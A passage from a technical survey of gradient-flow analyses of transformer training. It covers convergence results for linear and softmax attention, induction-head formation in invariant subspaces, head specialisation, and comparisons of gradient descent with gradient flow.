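dv/dt = tr(Λ²Uᵀ) − v tr(ΓΛUΛUᵀ)

In one dimension this is the two-weight model with target 1/Γ, apart from a constant factor in the speed. In any dimension, multiplying the first equation by U and the second by v shows that v² and the squared length of U (the sum of its squared entries, written ‖U‖²) change at the same rate. Their difference is therefore a conserved quantity. Every global minimum satisfies vU = Γ⁻¹, and if the difference starts at zero, the endpoint must be

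v = ‖Γ⁻¹‖^(1/2), U = Γ⁻¹/v

The proof that the flow gets there assumes that the value weight starts at v = σ and the block at U = σS, where S is a random symmetric matrix with Frobenius norm 1 and no negative eigenvalues. It also requires σ²√d‖Γ‖ < 2, where ‖Γ‖ here is the largest eigenvalue of Γ. For d = 20, N = 40 and Λ = I, σ must be below about 0.54.

This condition puts the starting loss below the loss at v = 0, where the model predicts zero for every input. Since the flow never raises the loss, v cannot reach zero, and the run stays away from the saddle at the origin. Along this path, the squared length of the gradient is at least μ times the excess loss for some constant μ > 0 (a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality). Since dL/dt = −‖∇L‖², the excess loss shrinks at least as fast as e^(−μt). The constant μ is roughly proportional to σ² when σ is small, so the guaranteed rate is slower for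 smaller initializations.

Independent Gaussian weights satisfy the starting condition with probability zero. That matters less than it seems, because the analysis of merged linear attention in the previous section showed that any run that converges elsewhere than the origin reaches a global minimum, and that all global minima compute the same function. If v² − ‖U‖² starts at h instead of zero, the endpoint has

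v² = ½(h + √(h² + 4‖Γ⁻¹‖²))

as in the two-weight model. Only the division of the product between v and U changes.

The trained model predicts βᵀΓ⁻¹x, where Γ is a fixed matrix that depends on the training distribution. Ordinary least squares would replace Γ⁻¹ with the inverse covariance of the inputs in the current prompt. In the example with d = 20 and N = 40, Γ is 1.525 times the identity, so even with an infinitely long test prompt the prediction is only about 66 per cent of the correct value. In general, one part of the error shrinks like 1/M, where M is the length of the test prompt, and another shrinks only like 1/N², where N is the length of the training prompts.

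If the inputs in a test prompt are c times larger than in training, the predictions are c² times too large, while least squares is unaffected. Training on prompts with varying covariances does not fix this. The flow again converges to a global minimum, but when the input variances follow an exponential distribution and prompts are long, the average prediction at that minimum is a third of the correct value. The error therefore comes from the architecture rather than the optimisation. GPT-2-style transformers that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett trained on similar tasks handled varying covariances better but were still less accurate than least squares at the largest input variances.

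### Softmax attention trained together with the other weights

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis*, keep the softmax and train separate query, key and value matrices and the linear layer that follows them. All of these start with independent Gaussian entries. They freeze only the signs in the output layer. The model must decide whether two particular words both occur in a text. Half of the texts contain both words, and the others contain one or neither. Every text also contains one common token, comparable to "the".

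Attention starts out almost uniform. The model's output is then roughly the sum of a score G over the tokens of the text, where G is the effect of the value weights and the linear layer on a token. Let G₁ and G₂ be the scores of the two words and G₃ that of the common token. Correct classification requires

G₁ + G₂ + G₃ > 0, G₁ + G₃ < 0, G₂ + G₃ < 0, G₃ < 0

For example, scores of 2, 2 and −3 satisfy all four. The common token therefore provides the threshold that a linear layer without a bias term lacks.

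The flow reaches such scores in two phases. First, G₁ and G₂ grow, while the common token receives almost no gradient because it appears equally often with both labels. Texts with only one of the words are then misclassified, so their gradients increase and push G₃ down. The model classifies every training text correctly after a flow time of order 1/m, up to logarithmic factors, where m is the width of the attention layer, but the loss is still large. In the second phase, all the weights change together, and the loss on both training and new texts falls below a bound that shrinks as a power of m.

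The hard part of the proof is showing that no group of texts keeps much larger errors than the others. If texts containing only the first word have larger errors than those containing only the second, G₁ grows more slowly than G₂, and this difference reduces the first group's errors faster. Yang and colleagues call this automatic balancing of gradients. They track inner products between the transformed words and between the neurons instead of tracking the matrices.

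The theorem also gives the learned part of the attention scores, which is positive between the two words and negative between either of them and the common token, as desired. But with the prescribed initialisation scales, it is only about 1/(L²m^(3/2)), up to logarithmic factors, where L is the length of the text. The random starting scores are about Lm times larger. Attention therefore stays nearly uniform for the whole period that the theorem covers, and almost all the useful learning happens in the value weights and the linear layer. The theorem proves that training everything at once succeeds, but not that it produces selective attention.

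The theorem covers training only up to a finite time, polynomial in m, because the logistic loss has no minimum at finite weights. It also assumes that word vectors are orthogonal and that each irrelevant word occurs only once in the training set.

### A Markov chain with a bad local minimum

Nearly every starting point leads to a good solution in the co-occurrence task, but not in a task with only two symbols. In this second task, the data is a first-order Markov chain of zeros and ones that switches from 0 to 1 with probability p and from 1 to 0 with probability q. The best predictor uses the current symbol, while a worse one always predicts the overall frequencies of 0 and 1.

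Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Local to Global*, start from a one-layer transformer whose input embedding doubles as its output weights. In experiments they found that its trained matrices have approximately rank one, and that matrices that start with rank one keep it. They therefore reduce the model to an embedding size e and a feed-forward weight w, set attention to zero, and assume that the bias takes its best value at every moment. The current symbol then shifts the log-odds of the next one by

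z = e²(1 + 2w|w|)

and the loss depends on the weights only through z. The best value of z is log[(1 − p)(1 − q)/(pq)], which is negative if p + q > 1, when the chain tends to alternate. Since e² cannot be negative, the model can reach that value only if w is below −1/√2, about −0.71.

Dividing the equation for e by the equation for w eliminates both the loss and the time, and integrating what is left gives the conserved quantity

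e² − w² − sign(w) log|w|

It becomes infinite as w approaches zero, so w never changes sign. For p + q > 1, every start with w ≥ 0 therefore ends at e = 0, where the model ignores the current symbol. These points are local minima. Starts with w between −0.71 and 0 also end there unless e is large enough:

e² > w² − log|w| − (1 + log 2)/2

At w = −0.02, for example, |e| must exceed 1.75. A common initialisation draws weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, so practically every run ends at a local minimum. If p + q < 1, runs with the same initialisation practically always reach a global minimum.

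The saddle-avoidance theorems don't rule out the bad endpoints, because those endpoints are minima. The theorems also don't cover the model's one saddle, at e = 0 and w = −1/√2, because it is flat, but the conserved quantity shows that gradient flow reaches it only from starting points on a curve. Larger steps of a realistic size would not prevent convergence to the bad minima either. The curvature at the local minima near w = 0 is 2pq(p + q − 1)/(p + q)², or 0.14 for p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, so gradient descent would need a step size above 14 to escape them.

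These regions are proved only for the two-weight reduction. When Makkuva and colleagues add a third weight a for the strength of a linearised attention layer, the conserved quantity gains a term −2a² and the flow still converges to a fixed point, but they do not derive which starting points lead to which fixed points. For the full transformer the evidence is experimental. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, training from a standard small initialisation reached a loss of 0.666, the same as the frequency-only predictor. Training from values corresponding to e = 0.5 and w = −1 reached the optimal loss, 0.619. In the reduced model, that start reaches a global minimum for any p and q.

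### When the weights grow without bound

When a classifier trained with cross-entropy can separate its data perfectly, larger weights always make its correct answers more confident, so only the direction of the weights can converge. For a linear classifier under gradient flow, the weights converge in direction to the max-margin solution, the one that classifies the hardest example as clearly as possible for weights of a given length. An example with margin a contributes about e^(−sa) to the loss when the weights have length s. As s grows, the examples with the smallest margin increasingly dominate the gradient and determine the direction.

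Convergence to the max-margin direction is extremely slow. For a single example x = (1, 0) with a positive label, the loss e^(−wᵀx) and starting weights (0, 1), the first weight is log(1 + t), the second stays at 1, and the max-margin direction is (1, 0). The loss falls like 1/t, but the ratio of the second weight to the first falls only like 1/log t. This ratio reaches 10 per cent at a flow time of about 22,000 and 1 per cent at about 10⁴³.

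In attention, a margin can separate tokens instead of labels. *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* (Sheen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a model with frozen prediction weights, where only the key and query matrices are trained. The frozen weights determine which token in each sequence is most useful for the classification. The loss would be lowest if the head attended only to that token, but softmax always gives the others some attention, so the key-query product must grow without bound. The margin is the smallest gap, across all sequences, between the attention score of the best token and that of any other.

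The limiting direction depends on the parametrisation. If a single matrix replaces the key-query product, gradient descent converges in direction to the matrix with the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) among those with a margin of at least 1. With separate key and query matrices, gradient flow instead minimises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), which favours low-rank matrices.

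Two coordinates are enough to show the difference. Let the key-query product be diagonal with entries b₁ and b₂, and let there be one sequence of two tokens, with margin 2b₁ + b₂. The smallest Frobenius norm for a margin of 1 belongs to (0.4, 0.2), and the smallest nuclear norm to (0.5, 0). If b₁ and b₂ are themselves the weights and start at zero, their gradients are always in the ratio 2 to 1, and so are the weights. If instead each is a key weight times a query weight, the solution is

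b₁ = ω² sinh(4s), b₂ = ω² sinh(2s)

where s increases with time and ω is the size of the starting weights. Now b₁/b₂ = 2 cosh(2s), which grows without limit, and the direction approaches (1, 0).

How soon this happens depends on the initialisation scale ω. With ω = 0.1, b₂ has fallen to a tenth of b₁ by the time the margin is about 1, but with ω = 1 the margin must first reach about 103. The margin grows roughly like the logarithm of time, so reaching 103 takes a flow time of more than 10⁴⁰. Both initialisations lead to the same limiting direction, but only the smaller one gets close to it in a run of realistic length.

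The conserved difference between the squared key and query weights, which shapes a finite endpoint, becomes negligible here as both weights grow.

Sheen and colleagues assume that the initial loss is small enough, that all tokens in a sequence other than the best one are equally useful, and that the key-query product starts at zero but no coordinate stays there. They also assume that the normalised product converges and prove what its limit is, so their theorem gives no rate of convergence. They first prove the result for diagonal key and query matrices. To extend it to full matrices, they assume that the initial matrices are aligned with the data and that the best tokens of different sequences are orthogonal. The result they cite from earlier work for a single merged matrix W also has conditions on the initialisation. Adam can favour a direction whose margin differs from the one in either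 result.

### Infinitely many heads, infinitely many layers

Enlarging the network can also make the problem tractable. If a layer averages the outputs of its heads, its output depends only on how the heads' weights are distributed, and with infinitely many heads this distribution can be a smooth density ρ. Training then follows a Wasserstein gradient flow on ρ, as in the token models discussed earlier, but over weights instead of tokens. Unlike in the neural tangent kernel limit, the weights of individual heads can move far from their starting values.

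*A Mean-Field Analysis of Multi-Head Self-Attention under Cross-Entropy Training* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) studies one causal attention layer with a fixed output matrix. The layer's predictions are linear in ρ, the density of heads over weights, so the cross-entropy loss is convex in ρ, though not in the weights of the heads. Let Φ(θ) be the rate at which the loss changes when a small amount of density is added at the weights θ. Each head moves down the gradient of Φ, so the flow stops when that gradient is zero wherever there are heads. The loss is at a global minimum only if every head is also where Φ is lowest over all possible weights.

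Convexity in ρ does not close this gap, because the flow can only move density continuously and cannot place a head at a distant point where it would be more useful. If all heads start with identical weights, for example, they stay identical and may stop at weights that are not optimal. Huan and Yuan therefore prove convergence only to the set of stationary distributions, not to a global minimum, and they assume that the weights stay in a bounded region. They also prove that the best network with N heads comes within a constant times 1/√N of the best possible ρ.

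Gao, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Global Convergence in Training Large-Scale Transformers*, show that training reaches a global minimum for a transformer with residual connections whose depth and width both go to infinity. They need weight decay, of strength λ, to keep the flow well defined for all time. Over any fixed training time, a network with L layers and M heads per layer differs from the infinite one by at most a constant times 1/L + √(log(L + 1)/M), though the constant may grow exponentially with training time. They conclude that the squared error of a large enough network, trained for long enough, stays below any chosen level plus a term proportional to λ.

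Gao and colleagues' theorem assumes that the distribution of weights converges, that it stays within a bounded region, and that its limit still covers a wide enough range of weights in at least one layer. The last condition prevents the flow from stopping too early. The theorem also requires that the attention layers or the feed-forward layers can approximate any continuous function, but it does not require a small initial loss. Gao and colleagues give only informal reasons for expecting the distribution to converge and remain spread out, and no explicit rate.

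*Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues, 2026) replaces these assumptions about the whole run with conditions on its start. The initial loss must be small and the neural tangent kernel must be positive. This kernel contains the inner products between the gradients of the model's outputs on different training examples. If it is positive, any error in the outputs produces a nonzero gradient. The model's layers contain only attention, with the key matrix fixed to the identity and an extra bias added to the query. The results do not depend on the number of tokens.

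A standard argument shows why a small loss helps. Suppose that ‖∇L‖² ≥ μL holds near the starting weights. Along the flow, √L then falls at a rate of at least (√μ/2)‖∇L‖. The speed of the weights is ‖∇L‖, so integrating gives

length of the path ≤ 2√(L₀/μ)

where L₀ is the initial loss. If L₀ is small, the path is too short to leave the region where the inequality holds, and the loss decreases at least as fast as e^(−μt) to a global minimum. Convergence is guaranteed precisely because the weights stay close to where they started. An ordinary random network, which has learned nothing, usually has a large loss, so the theorem fits it poorly.

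Barboni and colleagues also work out when the kernel is positive. Each training text defines a function of q, the logarithm of the average of e^(qᵀy) over the text's token vectors y. The condition is that no combination of these functions with nonzero coefficients equals a constant plus a linear function of q. Texts with tokens drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy it almost surely. Two texts violate it if their token vectors differ only by a common shift.

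### What the proofs assume

| Model | Simplified or frozen weights | Start | What the flow reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, regression (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett) | Merged key-query and value-output matrices, no softmax | Balanced, below a size limit | Global minimum, in closed form |
| Word co-occurrence (Yang and colleagues) | Output signs frozen | Gaussian | Nearly minimal loss at a finite time |
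| Markov chain (Makkuva and colleagues) | Two weights, attention zero | Any | Global or local minimum, depending on the start |
| Max-margin attention (Sheen and colleagues) | Prediction weights frozen | Small loss, diagonal or aligned matrices | Direction with the smallest nuclear norm |
| One layer, infinitely many heads (Huan and Yuan) | Output matrix frozen | Weights stay bounded | Stationary distributions |
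| Infinite width and depth (Gao and colleagues) | None required | Bounded distribution; convergence assumed | Nearly minimal loss, up to the effect of weight decay |
| Infinite width and depth, attention only (Barboni and colleagues) | Keys fixed | Small loss, positive kernel | Global minimum |

Merging weights to simplify a model changed the limiting direction in max-margin attention and removed most of the plateaus in linear attention. It can also remove a saddle. In the two-weight model, the origin is no longer a fixed point if a single weight replaces the product uv.

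Another common technique is to train in stages, freezing some of the weights while the others train to convergence and then swapping their roles. Each stage is a simpler, often convex, problem. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis of topic learning that trains a transformer this way. Makkuva and colleagues use a milder version, assuming that one part of the network, the bias, learns much faster than the rest.

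Training weights in stages can end at a quite different point from training them jointly. In the two-weight model started at (0.1, 0.05), freezing u and training v leads to (0.1, 10), which is already a minimum, so unfreezing u changes nothing. The joint flow from the same start ends near (1, 1). Both points have zero loss, but the sharpness is 100 at the first and 2 at the second, so gradient descent can settle at the first only with a step size below 0.02. In the co-occurrence model, by contrast, the two phases arise from the joint flow and are not imposed.

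Most of the proofs use the population loss, which removes any difference between fitting the training data and predicting new data. The co-occurrence and max-margin theorems use finite training sets but assume strong conditions on the tokens. The models with an explicit endpoint also have only one attention layer, and an induction head needs two.

None of the seven models includes layer normalisation, which can make gradient descent behave differently from gradient flow. If normalisation makes the loss independent of a weight vector's length, the gradient is perpendicular to that vector. The flow then keeps the length constant, but each step of gradient descent moves in a straight line perpendicular to the vector and so makes it longer.

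Over a fixed flow time, gradient descent approaches the flow as the step size shrinks. The regression and co-occurrence results therefore extend to gradient descent with a small enough step, because they show that the flow brings the loss below some level by a finite time. This argument does not determine how small the step must be. In the co-occurrence model, the first phase lasts a flow time of only about 1/m, so the step must be well below 1/m to follow it.

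There are fewer explicit results for discrete training than for gradient flow. For max-margin attention, the Frobenius-norm result was proved for gradient descent on the merged matrix, but Sheen and colleagues proved their nuclear-norm result for the flow. Comparing gradient descent with the flow over a fixed time doesn't extend the nuclear-norm result to gradient descent, because the limiting direction appears only as time goes to infinity. Huan and Yuan bound the gap between the infinite-head flow and SGD with finitely many heads, but only up to a fixed time. Their bound has separate contributions from the step size, the gradient noise and the number of heads. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) and Gao and colleagues (2024) left finite step sizes to future work.

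## Experiments on small transformers confined to invariant subspaces

Two softmax attention layers are enough to form an induction head. For models with two such layers, theorists have used symmetries of the training data to prove that the weights stay in a subspace of a few dozen dimensions. This leaves few enough variables that researchers can plot them, remove them one at a time, and in one case solve for them.

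### Nineteen numbers

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, study a recall task. Each sequence contains N pairs, each an item followed by its label, and then a repeat of one item, whose label the model must output. Items and labels are new random vectors of dimension D in every sequence, so memorising them does not help. Each pair also has a random position vector p. The item carries p and the label carries Mp, where the matrix M swaps the two halves of p.

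The model has two attention layers with one head each and a linear output layer. A single matrix replaces each key-query product, there are no value weights, and each layer concatenates its output with its input instead of adding the two. This leaves 28D² weights, or 28,672 for D = 32.

If all weights start at zero and the gradient averages over all possible sequences, gradient descent stays in a 19-dimensional subspace for any D and N. The proof applies one rotation or reflection E to all items and labels. The resulting data are equally likely, so the average gradient cannot change. But the same operation turns a gradient block A that connects items with items or labels into EᵀAE, so A = EᵀAE for every E. Choosing an E that flips the sign of one coordinate shows that the off-diagonal entries are zero, and an E that swaps two coordinates shows that the diagonal entries are equal. A is therefore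 a multiple of the identity, described by one number instead of D². Blocks that connect positions with positions reduce to a combination of the identity and M, and blocks that connect content with positions are zero. This leaves 3 numbers in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output layer.

In experiments with stochastic gradient descent, three of the 19 numbers account for the induction head:

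- α makes each label attend to the item before it.
- β makes the final item attend to the label whose preceding item matches it.
- γ makes the output copy what the second head retrieved.

The loss fell as these three grew. When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three, the curves were nearly the same and the induction head appeared slightly sooner.

### Why longer contexts delay the induction head

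The 2025 paper also derives when each variable in this three-variable model grows under gradient flow. The derivation assumes initialization at zero, orthogonal vectors of length one, and a final item that always repeats the last pair's item.

At first both heads attend evenly, and the second returns the average of the 2N vectors in the context. One of them is the correct label, so copying this average already lowers the loss a little:

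dγ/dt = (1 − γ)/N

The other two variables grow more slowly. The first head gives a label's own item a weight of only about 1/(2N), and the second head spreads its attention just as thinly. For large N and moderate α and β, the equations become

dβ/dt ≈ γe^α/(2N²), dα/dt ≈ β dβ/dt

so α ≈ β²/2, and α reaches ½ when β reaches 1. Muşat and colleagues count a variable as having emerged when it passes ½. They prove that γ emerges first, after a time proportional to N, followed by β and then α, both after times proportional to N². Integrating the approximate equations gives the constants: 0.69N for γ, about 0.96N² for β and about 1.7N² for α. With 100 pairs, these are flow times of about 69, 9,700 and 17,000, so doubling the context roughly quadruples the wait for the induction head. The factor e^α also speeds up its own growth. In this approximation α and β become infinite at a time of about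 2.5N², which explains why the loss falls abruptly after a long plateau.

Muşat and colleagues ran the three-variable model with a step size of 100, so that a flow time of 17,000 took 170 steps, and confirmed the quadratic growth. The theorem does not cover the full 19-dimensional model. The evidence that the other 16 variables do not matter comes from experiments with up to 32 pairs.

### A subspace for a whole class of tasks

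The 2026 paper by Musat and colleagues, from largely the same group, extends the result to "block-list tasks". In these tasks, a sequence consists of blocks of at most k tokens, and the model must continue the last block. Examples are recalling an item's label, predicting from in-context n-grams, and k-hop induction, where the answer to one lookup is the starting point of the next.

The training data must have three properties. Common tokens come in fixed pairs, such as a first name and its usual surname, and any relabelling that keeps the pairs intact gives equally likely sequences. Every block has a random position offset, so only distances within a block carry information. Rare tokens get new random vectors in every sequence, which prevents the model from memorising them.

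The proof begins with weights in the subspace, then relabels the tokens and shifts the offsets. Both changes rotate the input vectors. The attention scores do not change, because in the subspace they depend only on whether two tokens are identical or partners and on how far apart they are within a block. The output rotates together with the target, so the loss is also unchanged. Since the changed data are as likely as the original, the same rotation must leave the average gradient unchanged. The gradient entry that connects tokens a and b can then depend only on whether they are identical, partners or unrelated. For 16 common tokens, this reduces 256 entries to three numbers, or to two if the token vectors sum to zero, because the number for unrelated tokens then has no effect. For positions, only shifts of 0 to k − 1 places back remain.

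The average gradient therefore lies in the subspace. Because the subspace is linear, gradient descent on the average loss stays in it at any step size.

With blocks of two tokens, two layers and one head per layer, the subspace has 28 dimensions. The first head can attend to the same token, its partner, the same position or the previous position, which gives 4 dimensions. In the second layer, the query and the key can each use either a token's own vector or what the first head added to it. That gives 4 combinations for each of the 4 kinds of match, or 16 dimensions. The output layer can predict a token or its partner from any of four sources, which gives the other 8. Musat and colleagues trained a model of width 128 with 49,152 weights.

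The experiment used ordinary SGD for 250 steps of size 0.1. The weights aligned with the subspace, and only four of the 28 coefficients grew appreciably. Three were the α, β and γ of the induction head. The fourth, δ, makes the output layer predict the memorised partner of the current token. Training with the weights projected onto these four directions after every step closely resembled the unrestricted run.

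They also removed parts of the trained model. The full model answered 77 per cent of the questions that required the context. With only α, β and γ, it still answered 75 per cent, but removing any one of these three reduced this to at most 5 per cent. With only δ, it answered 99 per cent of the questions about memorised pairs and 1 per cent of those that required the context.

The same test shows that the alignment was incomplete. Keeping only the four directions lowered the loss from 1.41 to 1.06, so the other weights were still large enough to raise it. Most of that increase presumably came from weights outside the subspace, since the other 24 coefficients had barely grown. All of these results come from a single random seed.

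### How memorisation slows the induction head

The direction δ grows first because a single change to the output layer is enough to answer every question about a memorised pair. The prediction error on those questions is then close to zero, which weakens the gradient for the induction head.

Let f_r be the fraction of questions about rare tokens, and f_v the fraction of common-token questions for which the context pairs the token with something other than its usual partner. Musat and colleagues prove that memorisation multiplies the induction head's gradient by about

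f_r + (1 − f_r)f_v

If 10 per cent of questions are about rare tokens and 10 per cent of the others have an unusual partner, the factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. A flow that follows the same path at 0.19 times the speed takes about five times as long. If every token is common and always has its usual partner, the factor is zero and there is no pressure to learn from the context.

The formula is exact only when δ and the number of tokens are both very large. With 80 tokens, δ must be well above log 80 (about 4.4). The proof also assumes that the usual partner does not appear elsewhere in the context. In the run above, 90% of tokens were rare, so the factor was at least 0.9 and memorisation caused little delay.

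Repetition has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair occurs b times among many other pairs, the induction gradient is about b times as large. With b = 3, the factor of 0.19 becomes 0.57. Earlier experiments found that rare tokens, varying partners and repetition all encourage in-context learning, and these theorems give a reason for each.

### Three circuits and the starting values

In a three-layer model with one head per layer, any two layers can form an induction circuit. Musat and colleagues mapped how the initial weights determine which of the three circuits wins. They started every weight at zero except β, which lets layer 2 match tokens using what layer 1 fetched, and β″, which lets layer 3 match tokens using what layer 2 fetched. Across several thousand runs, they drew the initial values of both from the range 0 to 0.6. After every training step, they projected the weights onto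 the seven directions that the three circuits use. They identified the winner as the circuit with the lowest loss when they removed the other two.

| Circuit | Attends to the preceding token | Matches tokens | Nonzero at the start | Where it won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1 and 2 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | β | Large β and large β″ |
| Layers 1 and 3 | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Nothing | More often with larger β |
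| Layers 2 and 3 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | β″ | Large β″ |

The circuit with the largest starting weights did not always win, contrary to the simplest prediction. The circuit in layers 1 and 3 won in part of the map even though all its directions started at zero. A larger β made this more likely, although β belongs to a different circuit. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 won only when β and β″ were both large, even though β″ is not part of it.

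Musat and colleagues attribute this to the heads that the circuits share. The circuits in layers 1 and 2 and in layers 1 and 3 both need layer 1 to attend to the preceding token, so progress on one helps the other, and the boundary between their regions is gradual. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both of the others, so its boundaries are sharp. It needs layer 2 to attend to the preceding token, while the circuit in layers 1 and 2 needs layer 2 to match tokens. It also needs layer 3 to match against what layer 2 fetched, while the circuit in layers 1 and 3 needs layer 3 to match against what layer 1 fetched. A large β″ may help the circuit in layers 1 and 2 indirectly, by strengthening the circuit in layers 2 and 3 enough to hold back the one in layers 1 and 3. The training curves of 12 runs fit this explanation, but it has not been proved.

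The map covers two of seven starting values, and every run began exactly in the subspace. An ordinary random initialization of this model has about 260,000 nonzero weights, so we cannot use the map to predict which circuit such a run will learn.

### From the subspace to ordinary training

The theorems show that training started in the subspace stays there, but they do not show that training started elsewhere approaches it. Convexity explains part of the attraction. With the attention weights held fixed, the squared loss in the 2025 model is a convex quadratic function of the output weights, so gradient flow can never increase those weights' deviation from the subspace. This argument does not extend to the attention weights.

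Minibatch training keeps the weights exactly in the subspace of identical heads, but not in this one. Only the gradient averaged over all sequences lies in this subspace, so each minibatch pushes the weights slightly out.

The theorems also treat each key-query product as a single matrix W = QKᵀ. When Q and K are trained separately, W moves along −(GKKᵀ + QQᵀG) rather than −G, where G is the gradient with respect to W. Even if G lies in the subspace, this sum may not, unless QQᵀ and KKᵀ have a suitable form, such as a multiple of the identity. With random weights, both are close to multiples of the identity if the head has many more dimensions than there are token and position vectors. In 2025, Muşat and colleagues trained such a model, with head dimension 2048 and 64 vectors, using AdamW and separate query, key, value and output weights. After 300 steps from a random start, each layer's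 weights showed the predicted pattern plus some noise. Practical language models have much narrower heads than this model.

The 2026 theorem fixes the value weights and requires each head to write into its own set of directions, orthogonal to every other head's. Musat and colleagues' construction needs a width of 32 × (1 + H)^L for L layers with H heads each. This gives 128 for the two-layer model and 1,024 for five layers with one head each, but about 7 × 10¹⁴ for 12 layers with 12 heads each. They sketch an extension to learned value weights but describe it as incomplete.

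Two details of the theory are wrong. The theorem assumes that the common tokens' vectors are orthogonal to each other and sum to zero, which is impossible for nonzero vectors. The symmetry argument for tokens seems to need only equal lengths and equal angles, which vectors that sum to zero can have. The paper also claims that the result extends to feed-forward layers because their activation function commutes with the rotations. But applying GELU to each coordinate and then a position rotation gives a different result from rotating first.

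The broadest evidence of attraction comes from a five-layer model that Musat and colleagues trained with AdamW on two-hop induction. After training, they projected its weights onto the subspace, removed directions one at a time while the loss stayed low, and recovered a working circuit. AdamW rescales each weight separately, so the theorem does not guarantee that training would stay in the subspace even if it started there.

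### Heads that learn the same pattern before they specialise

The competing heads in the three-layer model are in different layers and have different roles. Heads in the same layer are interchangeable, and two studies from 2026 examine how they come to differ.

Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with three heads on sequences in which each token depends on the 12 tokens before it. These 12 tokens form three groups of four, with the nearest group the most important. At step 60 all three heads attended mainly to the nearest group. By step 300 one head had shifted to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group.

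The theory covers a simpler task, regression on independent inputs, with attention that depends only on position. Under gradient flow, heads that start identical, with weights that already favour the most important position, all converge to attending only to that position, and each learns an equal share of its effect. If the heads differ by ε at the start, they stay close to this path for a time of at least order log(1/ε). In the experiments, heads whose attention weights started at exactly zero learned only the first pattern.

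When one head starts to leave, its value weights change before its attention has fully moved, so it adds a wrong contribution from the old position, which the other heads cancel. If the departing head still gives half its attention to the old position, each of the two other heads does best by learning minus a quarter of the departing head's new value matrix. Yüksel and colleagues found the same negative alignment in a simplified transformer trained on the original task. They prove that the departing head ends on the second most important position, but only in a model where the other heads adjust instantly, and only if the run has already started to leave the saddle.

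*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) uses a task in which one token of a sequence contains a signal and the others contain only noise. The signal combines a few hidden directions in a space of dimension D, with weights that vary between sequences. Each head learns one vector that scores the tokens, and the model averages the heads' outputs. The analysis tracks how well each head's vector aligns with the hidden directions. For large D, SGD follows gradient flow in these alignments if the step size divided by the batch size is much smaller than 1/D. In simulations with D = 10,000, the theory closely matched SGD.

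All heads first align with the average signal, in a flow time that does not depend on D. They specialise only after a time proportional to log D, because a random starting vector's alignment with any hidden direction is about 1/√D and grows exponentially. In the simulations, the first phase took about one unit of flow time and specialisation began after about ten. The proof assumes a weak average signal and small starting weights, but the same two phases appeared in simulations without these restrictions.

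In Yüksel and colleagues' study, the heads learn the most important pattern together, whereas in Sagitova and colleagues' study they learn the average signal together. The studies also differ in what happens to redundant heads. Yüksel and colleagues' heads have trainable value weights and can correct each other. In Sagitova and colleagues' basic model, every head has the same fixed weight in the average, so a head that fails to specialise keeps adding noise. Sagitova and colleagues show that softmax is therefore generally not optimal for their task, and propose normalising each head by the combined scores of all heads, so that the model can in effect switch some heads off.

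In both models the flow preserves the symmetry between heads, so something else must break it, and the possible sources depend on which heads count as symmetric. Identical heads stay identical even under SGD, so in the experiments of Yüksel and colleagues any difference between heads had to come from the starting weights. Sagitova and colleagues call heads unspecialised if they are equally aligned with the hidden directions, even if their vectors differ in every other direction. Heads that differ in this way respond differently to the same minibatch, so gradient noise can also make them specialise.

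## Experiments that run the flow beside gradient descent

Researchers can also test the flow directly by solving its equation numerically for a real network, training the same network by gradient descent from the same starting weights, and measuring how far apart the two runs drift.

### The design of Cohen and colleagues

Cohen and colleagues ran gradient flow beside gradient descent in their 2021 study of the edge of stability. Gradient descent is Euler's method applied to the flow, so they approximated the flow with a more accurate method, fourth-order Runge-Kutta, which evaluates the gradient four times per step and combines the results. They set each step size to 1 or ½ divided by the most recently measured sharpness, which keeps the integration stable however sharp the loss becomes.

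They then ran gradient descent with several step sizes η, chosen so that the values of 2/η were evenly spaced between the flow's starting sharpness and its maximum. Every step used the full training set, so there was no minibatch noise. At each flow time t they measured the distance between the flow's weights and the weights of gradient descent at step t/η. Storing every weight vector would have taken too much disk space, so they stored and compared random projections of the weights.

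Most of the runs used 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Cohen and colleagues trained eleven fully connected and convolutional networks to classify these images, using five activation functions and two losses. They also trained three standard image classifiers on all of CIFAR-10, a linear network with 20 layers, and a transformer with two layers and two heads that learned to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles.

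| Network | Sharpness rises to about 2/η | Gradient descent follows the flow until then |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth activations | Yes | Yes |
| ReLU, hardtanh or max-pooling | Yes, though some level off slightly below | Some do |
| VGG and ResNet on all of CIFAR-10 | Yes | Yes |
| 20-layer linear network | Yes | No |
| Transformer | Yes | No |

For the smooth networks, the distance from the flow stayed close to zero until the sharpness reached 2/η, then immediately began to grow. The Euler error of the earlier theorems was therefore tiny compared with the effect of instability. For such networks, the flow's sharpness is enough to predict how long gradient descent will follow it. Gradient descent follows the flow to the end if the sharpness along the flow never exceeds 2/η, and otherwise leaves it near the point where the sharpness crosses that value.

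This rule did not hold for the transformer. Its sharpness rose along the flow, and under gradient descent it rose to 2/η and stayed there, but gradient descent moved away from the flow from the start of training, long before instability could explain it. Cohen and colleagues do not explain why. Gradient descent with small enough steps would follow the flow, so the steps they tried must have been too large for this network. They also stopped training after 15,000 steps, well before the transformer had finished learning, so the experiment does not show how different the final weights would have been.

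Gradient descent can need many more steps to finish training when its step size is small enough to follow the flow throughout. For the VGG network whose sharpness reached 2227.6 under the flow, η would have to be below 2/2227.6, or about 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, training took 329 steps, but that step size is stable only up to a sharpness of about 12.5.

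### Why sharp minima repel gradient descent

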